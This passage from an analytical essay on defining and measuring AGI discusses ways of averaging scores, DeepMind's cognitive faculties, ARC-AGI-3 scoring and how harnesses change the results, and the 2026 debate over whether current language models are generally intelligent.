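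But the geometric mean exaggerates small differences near zero. If GPT-5 had passed one more test, worth a single point, by recalling a phone number after two days, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57 to 58 per cent and its geometric mean from 0 to 49 per cent. Fourati considers it a merit that the score rises most when the weakest ability improves, but recalling one phone number is too small an improvement to justify a rise of 49 points.

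Results under a strict mean also depend on how finely researchers divide the abilities. GPT-5 got 6 points out of 10 for auditory processing, mostly for recognising speech, and none for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati took the geometric mean of those smaller parts, GPT-5's auditory score fell from 60 per cent to almost nothing. Scoring people this way would also lower the scores of the many intelligent people who can't keep a beat. A blind person would get 0 for visual processing and therefore 0 overall, which is an absurd measure of that person's intelligence.

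Fourati supports his average by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent. His average for GPT-5, 24 per cent, is closer to those scores than the other mean, 58 per cent. This is weak support, because a score on one set of puzzles and an average over ten abilities aren't on the same scale, and slightly easier puzzles would have brought the scores closer to 58 per cent.

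The choice of mean affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies under this definition. Component scores can't go above 100 per cent, so a system with full marks in mathematics can't earn extra points there to make up for a missing one in memory. All of these means therefore reach 100 per cent only when every component does. For a system that falls short, the ten separate scores are a better guide to how close it is than any average.

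### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also divides intelligence into ten parts but draws the lines differently. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking;
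- executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Metacognition includes noticing one's own errors, so a system that delivers a map labelled "Onegon" without comment would lose marks. *A Definition of AGI* penalises invented facts but has no component for checking one's work. DeepMind leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware, and recommends measuring it separately. GPT-5 lost more points on speed than on anything else except long-term storage, so leaving speed out would have changed its profile considerably.

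The two schemes also treat maps differently. DeepMind's scheme spreads spatial abilities across several faculties, including perception, memory and problem solving. Its list of outputs leaves out pictures because people can't produce an image directly, the way some AI systems can. A map written as code would test a model's ability to generate code, but a picture of the same map wouldn't clearly fit any category. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people need tools to draw a complicated picture, but still give 3 points for producing images and video.

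DeepMind proposes building a profile of each system by giving it a wide range of private tests in different formats. An independent body would check the tests and the results. A large sample of adults would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools, and the profile would show the percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty.

The paper includes no scores for real systems, and its example profiles are all invented. Many of the tests don't exist yet. Google started a competition for outsiders to design tests for five of the faculties, according to its announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Kahn puts the prize money at $200,000.

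The paper says that lagging behind people on even one faculty would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. Kahn also takes the paper to mean that a system must at least match the median person on all ten faculties to be AGI, but the paper sets no such threshold.

Few people would pass a test that required them to beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would pass. It is therefore normal to fall slightly below the median on at least one faculty. Scoring below nearly everyone on one faculty, as GPT-5 presumably would on remembering last week's conversations, is a much better reason to deny that a system has human breadth.

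### Human tests on machines

A test that measures people well can measure machines poorly. Psychologists call this a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In one of the working-memory tests in *A Definition of AGI*, the test-taker repeats a short list of words in order. A person has to remember the list, but a language model only has to copy it from its input. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text, but this is weak evidence that it could keep track of a changing situation.

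An AI system can also fail at one skill while doing well at a related one. GPT-4 scored zero for its ability with letters, which testers check with questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry". A person who couldn't answer would probably have trouble reading, but GPT-4 could read quite well. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its trouble with letters partly to the fact that it received words as tokens that don't show their spelling.

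A psychologist can predict a lot about a person from a few pattern puzzles only because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this correlation may not hold for AI systems, and give that as their reason for not counting reasoning more heavily than the other components. That is sensible, but the same doubt applies to their list of ten components, because the theory behind it grouped abilities by how they vary together in people. A similar study of AI systems might produce different groups. For example, it might group reading with mathematics, because both improve with more training text.

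The scores are still informative. If a model can't recall a conversation from two days ago, it lacks a useful ability, whatever psychologists would call it, and we need little theory to interpret that failure. It is much less safe to infer from a pass that a model has the broad ability the test stands for, especially since many of the suggested tests are public and a developer may have trained on them. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rewording the questions and trying similar new ones, and they usually treat a pass mark on a public dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

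### Which people to compare with

The tests apply several different standards for a "well-educated adult". For speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require the 90th percentile. For science, a system needs only the top mark in two subjects of the Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit. Typically, about four in five of those who sit the exams get a lower mark. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level geometry and multivariable calculus.

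Few people with a good degree would pass all of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 per cent describes someone "highly proficient" in every area rather than an ordinary graduate. They don't report a total for a real person, so we can't tell whether GPT-5's 57 per cent was far below a typical well-educated adult's score or closer to it. The examples are also in English and many of the exams are American, so a well-educated adult from Hanoi would lose some points.

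DeepMind would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. That is an easier standard to beat, and the difference can be large. Suppose adults in general average 50 marks on a map test, with a standard deviation of 15, while geography teachers average 75, with a standard deviation of 10. A model with 60 marks would beat about 75 per cent of the adults but about 7 per cent of the teachers, and a company could truthfully advertise the first figure.

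### Changing the weights

Even when components have equal weights, the total score depends on how abilities are divided among them. *A Definition of AGI* has three components for memory, so memory makes up 30 per cent of the total. If it combined storage and retrieval into one component, a model that forgets everything would lose fewer points.

GPT-5's total score depends on how the components are weighted. Someone who cares mostly about schoolwork might give 20 per cent each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and divide the rest equally among the other seven components. GPT-5 would then score 74 per cent. Someone who wants an assistant that learns on the job might give long-term storage 30 per cent and divide the rest equally among the other nine, and GPT-5 would score 44 per cent. Both sets of weights are plausible, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings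 could be reasonable. They also recommend publishing the ten scores with the total, which lets readers apply their own weights.

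## Testing unfamiliar problems and deciding what help to allow

A developer may have raised some of those ten scores by training the model on similar questions, no matter how a reader weights them. Testers can reduce this problem by using questions that no model has seen. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series of tests, which began with Chollet's ARC puzzles and follows his view of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

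In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

Every puzzle has its own rule and the official test questions are private, so a model can't simply recall the answers. But a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, says that leading models have probably had this kind of practice, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used "green" for the number 3 and "magenta" for the number 6. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't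 mention ARC.

By November 2026 the best scores on the first two versions were 98.5 and 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so we can learn little more about the leading models from either.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games that the foundation's designers invented for it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, though some games allow only a few of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

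The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning. One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to work all of this out by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine things the player learned in earlier levels.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowing a particular language or culture gives no advantage. Players need only basic ideas, for instance that objects persist and bounce, or that some things pursue goals. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of these private games to test commercial models.

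The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = (median person's moves ÷ model's moves)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only people who finished a level towards the median for that level. A model scores 0 for a level it doesn't finish, and at most 1.15 for any level. The methodology gives level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, then averages the scores across games.

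Suppose the median person takes 20 moves on each of a game's six levels. A model finishes the first two levels in 20 moves each and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. The scoring squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, so a model that needs twice as many moves, for example through trial and error, gets a quarter of the credit for that level. This model's score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or 23 per cent, even though it finished four of the six levels.

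The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without losing marks. It also doesn't account for any practice on similar games during training, which a full measure of learning efficiency in Chollet's sense would have to include.

### The scores in order

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at the launch in March, 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize was then comparing models with the second-best of ten players. It later switched to the median player, and in the revised paper Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score, 0.50 per cent. A model could get the second score by finishing only the first level, as efficiently as the median person, in about one game out of ten.

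ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It described its minimal set-up in March as using no harness, but some software still had to pass each frame to the model and carry the model's replies forward, much as the Standard harness does. The Standard scores for the three newest models in the table come from a news article, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

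| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard or similar | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The news article's Standard scores are less certain than the rest, though its adapter scores match ARC Prize's table. That table doesn't label the harness used, but the 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score, because the table shows adapter scores for the other models that have both Standard and adapter scores.

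Some of the improvement may come from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public and could have trained it on similar ones. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better reasoning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is a reason not to assume that a private game is completely unfamiliar to a model just because the model hasn't seen it, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the test.

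### What the adapter kept between moves

A language model doesn't retain its last move, so the harness has to send it a record of the game each time. The Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes in its replies, but not its private reasoning, the text it produces before answering. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read. It also uses compaction, which means summarising the older parts of a long conversation.

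OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again on every move. The official harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only 42 frames would fit. People need about 50 moves for one level of the public game vc33, and a model that took as many could lose its record of the start of the level before finishing it.

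When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as many tokens. Opus 5's score of 30.16 per cent, which some people compared with Sol's 38.3, came from the private games, which are harder.

Astra's results, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, show a similar effect at every setting for how much the model reasons:

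| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none", which should have left little private reasoning to keep. Compaction and the fuller record of the game may therefore have helped at least as much as the retained reasoning. On the Standard harness, "none" unexpectedly did better than "low", possibly because a model with reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

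### Which score to use

The argument for using the 62.7 per cent figure is that every company's model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

A plain interface also keeps the engineers' intelligence from contributing to the score. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few public games in mind, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. On a variant of TR87, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On BP35, another public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 with or without it. The harness evidently supplied a strategy that helped with some games but not others.

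OpenAI's adapter is different because neither of its features is specific to ARC. The company uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. In July, Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

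The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. I'd use 99.9 per cent, or the 98.6 per cent at maximum effort, to judge the system that OpenAI sells, and 62.7 per cent to compare Astra with another company's model on the same terms. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

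Mixing the two sets of scores is misleading. The most widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large gap. The harness can even change which of two models scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness but loses to it if Fable's 97.7 per cent is an adapter score.

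### How well people do

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35.

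OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent. Although OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, the estimate is plausible because most attempts ended before the last level, and half of the people who finish a level take at least as many moves as the median.

In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objects that the scoring guarantees people a high score, because ARC Prize dropped games that too few people could solve and then set the baseline using only the players who succeeded. This is a fair objection to treating 100 per cent as an ordinary person's score, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that people can solve the games without training, which is what made the models' scores in March so striking.

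The average may also understate what people can do. Players had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned only $5 extra for each one they finished. Many probably gave up early, since the median failed attempt lasted less than six minutes.

With these reservations, even Astra's lower score, 62.7 per cent on the harder private games, is above OpenAI's estimate for an average person on the easier public ones. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. But the $18,817 run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

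### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize says Astra's results are meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, mainly because the games are narrow in format. They always respond to a move in the same way, and each has a fixed goal that the player can reach. Many real problems have neither property. A person starting a business, for example, has to decide what would count as success, and the same action may work one day and fail the next.

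This is compatible with ARC Prize's earlier statement that the gap between people and machines on these games was its "receipt" for the claim that AGI didn't exist yet, though it can look like a change of standard. ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. A system that can't learn a game that ordinary people pick up in ten minutes lacks something they have, but a system that can learn it may still lack other things.

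Tufa Labs, for example, won the ARC-AGI-3 part of ARC Prize's 2026 contest with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. ARC Prize describes the team's entry for an earlier round as a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The contest used different private games, so we can't compare its scores exactly with Astra's 62.7 per cent, but hardly anyone would call a system built for these games more general than Astra.

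Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. Until then, the leading models' adapter scores are too close to 100 per cent to show which model learns best.

### May the model use a boundary file?

The same question about help arises with maps, because a model that can run code could load a downloaded file of borders into a plotting library. One argument for allowing this is that professional map-makers use data and software too, and that finding a reliable file, matching names to shapes and checking the result all take some ability. The argument against is that the file already contains most of what the test was meant to measure.

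Testers should withhold the file if they want to judge memory or spatial reasoning, and allow it if they want to judge usefulness at work. If they allow it, they should preferably set a task that requires more than the file. Marcus's map of states with major ports and above-average income is a good choice, because the system still has to find the data and decide which states qualify.

When a claim compares a model with people, both should get comparable help, or the tester should state the difference. ARC Prize stated the difference when it ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. In the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

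For a map of Africa, the pairs might look like this:

| Help for the model | Comparable help for people | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No web search or code | Pencil and paper, no atlas | Memory and drawing |
| Code, but no map data | Squared paper, ruler and calculator | Memory, with less need for drawing skill |
| A boundary file and a plotting library | The same file and mapping software they know | Using data correctly |
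| Web search and code | Web search and mapping software | Making a map as a job |

Help can be comparable without being identical. For example, a geography teacher who can't program can't use a Python library, so it would be fairer to give the teacher ordinary mapping software. People and models should also have the same chance to look at the finished map and correct it.

Whether an AI system does better than people can depend on what help is allowed. In the test with invented rooms described in text, Gemini 3 Pro made better maps than people without instruments, but worse maps than people with protractors and compasses.

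## Weighing the claim that current systems are general

Astra's scores on ARC's games helped convince some people that AGI arrived in September 2026. But others had claimed AGI was already here in 2023, when the best language models still made mistakes in simple arithmetic and GPT-4 couldn't trace the coast of Africa. They based their argument on the range of tasks the models could attempt rather than how well they did them, so a bad map is only weak evidence against it.

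### General but not very good

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that engineers decide what a narrow system should do and train it on examples. Even a system trained on many tasks is narrow, they argue, because it can do only what the engineers thought of. A language model can also attempt a task that a user has just made up. In one of their examples, the user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. "Give" and "take" would be a good answer.

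"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argues that the leading AI models were already general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input they could handle, the languages they used and their ability to follow new instructions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models invented court cases, but compare them with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it for many different jobs, and we now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

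The comparison fairly suggests that a system can be broad but perform badly. The Levels of AGI grid, also from 2023, put ChatGPT in its general column at the lowest level, "Emerging". But ENIAC could correctly run any program that fit in it, whereas a language model accepts almost any request and may get it wrong.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also made the stronger claim that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided someone can put it into words and score the answer. Listing points along the African coast is such a task, and GPT-4 consistently failed it. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave GPT-4 no points for on-the-spot reasoning. The models of 2023 were unusually broad, but calling them competent at nearly any such task was an exaggeration.

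Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied about a week later that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new. He recalled that in the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had apparently expected to solve computer vision in a summer. Past failed predictions are a good reason to be careful about a new claim, but they don't show that it's false.

Agüera y Arcas still defends the claim about breadth. He thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He also thinks predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it gains many other abilities. Musser points out that language doesn't have this role in people, since some people who lose the ability to use words after brain damage can still play chess, but this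 is a weak objection to a claim about machines. A stronger one is that fluent models have often had trouble with layouts and borders, which text describes poorly.

### The case in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious claim, that current models have general intelligence at about the human level. Four academics at the University of California San Diego wrote it as an invited comment for Nature, published in February 2026. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

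Much of their argument removes requirements that they consider unfair. Erika Johnson, who described it for the university, lists four:

- perfection, because even experts make mistakes in their own fields;
- universality, because nobody can do every cognitive task;
- human likeness, because a brain is only one way to build a mind;
- superintelligence, because a system can be general without being better than people.

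They then propose three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What a system must do | Met by February 2026, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Read and write, and hold an adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, reason well about creative and practical matters | Yes |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No |

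Chen and colleagues don't require the third tier, because hardly anyone reaches it. They argue that we judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

They are right to reject the four requirements, and doing so answers many weak objections. A single mislabelled map of the United States, for example, shows only that a system isn't perfect. But rejecting those requirements doesn't show that a system meets the definition, which covers almost all cognitive tasks. The evidence in the expert tier comes from a much smaller number of them.

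When a person passes a good law exam, we assume they can also handle related questions that weren't on it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against assuming this about a language model, because its developers may have trained it for the type of question on the exam. They are two of the best-known defenders of the claim that AGI is here, but they agree with its critics that exam results prove less about machines than about people.

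Rejecting the four requirements also doesn't justify overlooking the lack of a whole ability. GPT-5 scored zero on remembering new information for days, which almost everyone can do. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubts that such deficits would stop someone from being generally intelligent. He has a point, since a person with severe amnesia can still reason about a wide range of subjects. But that person would find most jobs very difficult without help, so a similar system could be general in Chen's sense and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

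### Goals, bodies and world models

Some replies on Daily Nous concern how quickly Chen and colleagues dealt with objections. For example, Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner replied that a generally intelligent system arguably has to form new goals when its situation changes.

People's cognitive tasks include deciding what to do without being told, so a definition of general intelligence based on almost all such tasks can't ignore this ability completely. An oracle that answered every question correctly would surely count as intelligent even without it. ARC's games test a modest version of the ability, because the player has to find out what counts as winning.

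Chen and colleagues accuse critics who say general intelligence requires a body of anthropocentric bias, noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story finds the charge puzzling, because their own definition compares machines with humans, and humans use their bodies for some cognitive tasks. Chen and colleagues could solve the problem by limiting their definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did in "Levels of AGI", which would make their claim easier to defend but narrower.

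Critics also say that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues answer that to have one, a system only needs to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. That standard may be too low, since one network in the taxi-route study handled detours well even though its routes implied an impossible street map.

Chen and colleagues are less convincing about learning. Language models need far more examples than children do, but they argue that a chess master who trained for ten years is as good as one who trained for one. The two do play chess equally well, but if both took up shogi, most of us would expect the one who learned chess in a year to do better. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, expects a truly intelligent system to read far less than people do and learn much better. For anyone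 who agrees with Bach or Chollet, the chess example leaves out the most important part of intelligence, which is how efficiently a system learns.

Chen and colleagues also compare models' invented facts with people's false memories. The commenter nikolasdi replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you the limits of their knowledge, while a model's errors are unpredictable. Testers can measure this difference by asking people and models how sure they are of each answer and comparing their stated confidence with how often they are right.

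### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up answers in a table that listed every possible question with a good answer, but nobody would call the machine intelligent.

No one could build the table. If questions could be up to 1,000 characters long and use 30 different symbols, it would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ rows, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. He is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But if a real system answers thousands of new questions well, we can be sure it isn't using such a table, so we learn little from the example about any system we might test.

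His other argument is more useful. We can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but we would look more closely if we knew that someone had filled the shop with good imitations. Similarly, companies train language models to produce human-sounding answers, so a good answer from a model is weaker evidence than the same answer from a person. That is a reason to give models harder and less familiar tests, but not to ignore the results.

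Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already divided objections of this kind into two types. A prescriptive critic demands that an intelligent system be built in a certain way, however well it performs, while an empirical critic predicts that a system built in the wrong way will perform badly. They would answer a prescriptive critic by improving the test if it misses something, and an empirical critic by pointing to a system that passes. They discuss Marcus as one of the critics because he thinks robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Every new ability counts against his objection if it is empirical, but no test result could change his mind if it is prescriptive.

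### The reply from Marcus and his co-authors

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of their response in Nature to Chen and colleagues. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers train models on the benchmarks or similar material, so a high score doesn't show that a model will still succeed when the problem changes slightly. They cite a study of medical AI in which models kept giving correct answers when important inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions.

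They also describe an experiment on judging how reliable news sources are. Models often gave the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models still tended to rate sources confidently. This is better evidence than the look-up table because it shows that reaching answers differently has a practical consequence. If you need to know when a rating is uncertain, such a model could mislead you even if it agrees with people on average.

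Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite 2023 studies of how many job tasks AI could do, which are too old to be much use in judging the models of 2026. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Such a small effect doesn't prove that the technology is narrow, because businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology. But it is evidence against the claim that firms can already replace most office workers with software, since they would have a strong incentive to do so quickly.

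Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the other side of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that people later replaced this with benchmark scores or economic value. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly economic, though it set a much higher standard than good test scores. The critics are right that some people now use a lower standard for AGI, even if they are wrong about where the economic definition came from.

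*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the Nature comment, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many readers take AGI to mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything, so they may hear a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Facts and words

In several places where Chen and Marcus seem to disagree about what machines can do, they accept the same facts but differ on what the definition of general intelligence should require.

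| Question | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Type of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models set their own goals? | No, and they don't need to | No, and AGI requires it | Words |
| Does it matter how a model reaches its answers? | No, we can judge by behaviour | Yes, similar answers can hide different processes | Philosophy |
| How reliable must a model be? | About as reliable as people | Reliable under uncertainty and novelty | Words, and facts about error rates |
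| Do high scores carry over to new problems? | To a large extent | Often not | Facts |

Only new evidence can answer the last question, and some has arrived since February. Astra learned most levels of ARC's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median successful person. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' description of current systems as "brittle", at least for small games with fixed goals. The critics also wrote that solving some open mathematical problems didn't show much, partly because a few of the problems were obscure rather than deep, but that argument had become much harder to make by the end of November.

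No experiment will settle the first question in the table. Even if a model passed every test on Chen's list, a critic could still deny that it was AGI on the grounds that it waits for instructions.

### September 2026

OpenAI's Greg Brockman ended the briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that a few months earlier he had said he was "70 to 80% there". Mondaq's *Special Edition* adds that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold. OpenAI's launch posts listed test scores and didn't use the term "AGI".

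Reports differ on whether Brockman gave a definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither he nor Jensen Huang gave a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase is too vague to help much. Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant, what the systems were smarter at, and with what tools.

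Huang's post went further than Brockman's remarks. The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang replied by crediting Nvidia's chips and announcing that another 400,000 were on the way. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang had declared AGI twice before. In March he had accepted a billion-dollar company as the test for AGI, but in September he didn't mention it.

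Forrester quotes Marcus calling Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus has interests too. He sold an AI company to Uber, writes books and a newsletter critical of current AI, and has argued for a different approach for years. His reputation would suffer if most people came to agree that language models were generally intelligent. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, and Norvig used to be its director of research. Chen and his co-authors work at a university, so they have less money at stake, but they have also publicly committed to an answer.

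People on both sides have interests at stake, so we can't use those interests to judge the claim. They do matter when a speaker, like Huang, offers no evidence, because the reader then has only the speaker's word.

### Researchers with less at stake

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but few definitions of general intelligence require a system to match every human ability. Each such failure would also need the same checks as a bad map before it counted as strong evidence. Walsh's more useful point is that ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

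Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence for AGI. He isn't entirely neutral, because ARC Prize makes tests for AGI and so has a reason to think more are needed. But ARC Prize would also have gained good publicity by announcing that a perfect score on its test meant AGI, and it chose not to.

The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. This is a very demanding test of general intelligence, since most people can't do everything an experienced AI researcher can. Goertzel leads a foundation with its own AI projects, so he has a stake in the field, though perhaps not in Astra.

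Roytburg also interviewed Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who said that we had "absolutely" not achieved AGI. Halperin had asked a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is a reasonable complaint about autonomy. However, Halperin was using GPT-5.6, so his experience doesn't show how much supervision Astra would have needed.

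Halperin prefers to look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. He argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, these rates should rise by about as much. Astra's release hardly changed them, which suggests investors didn't expect it to transform the economy soon. That is relevant to OpenAI's charter, but it is little evidence against Chen's claim, because a system could reason as broadly as a person and still be too expensive for most jobs or too hard to trust with them.

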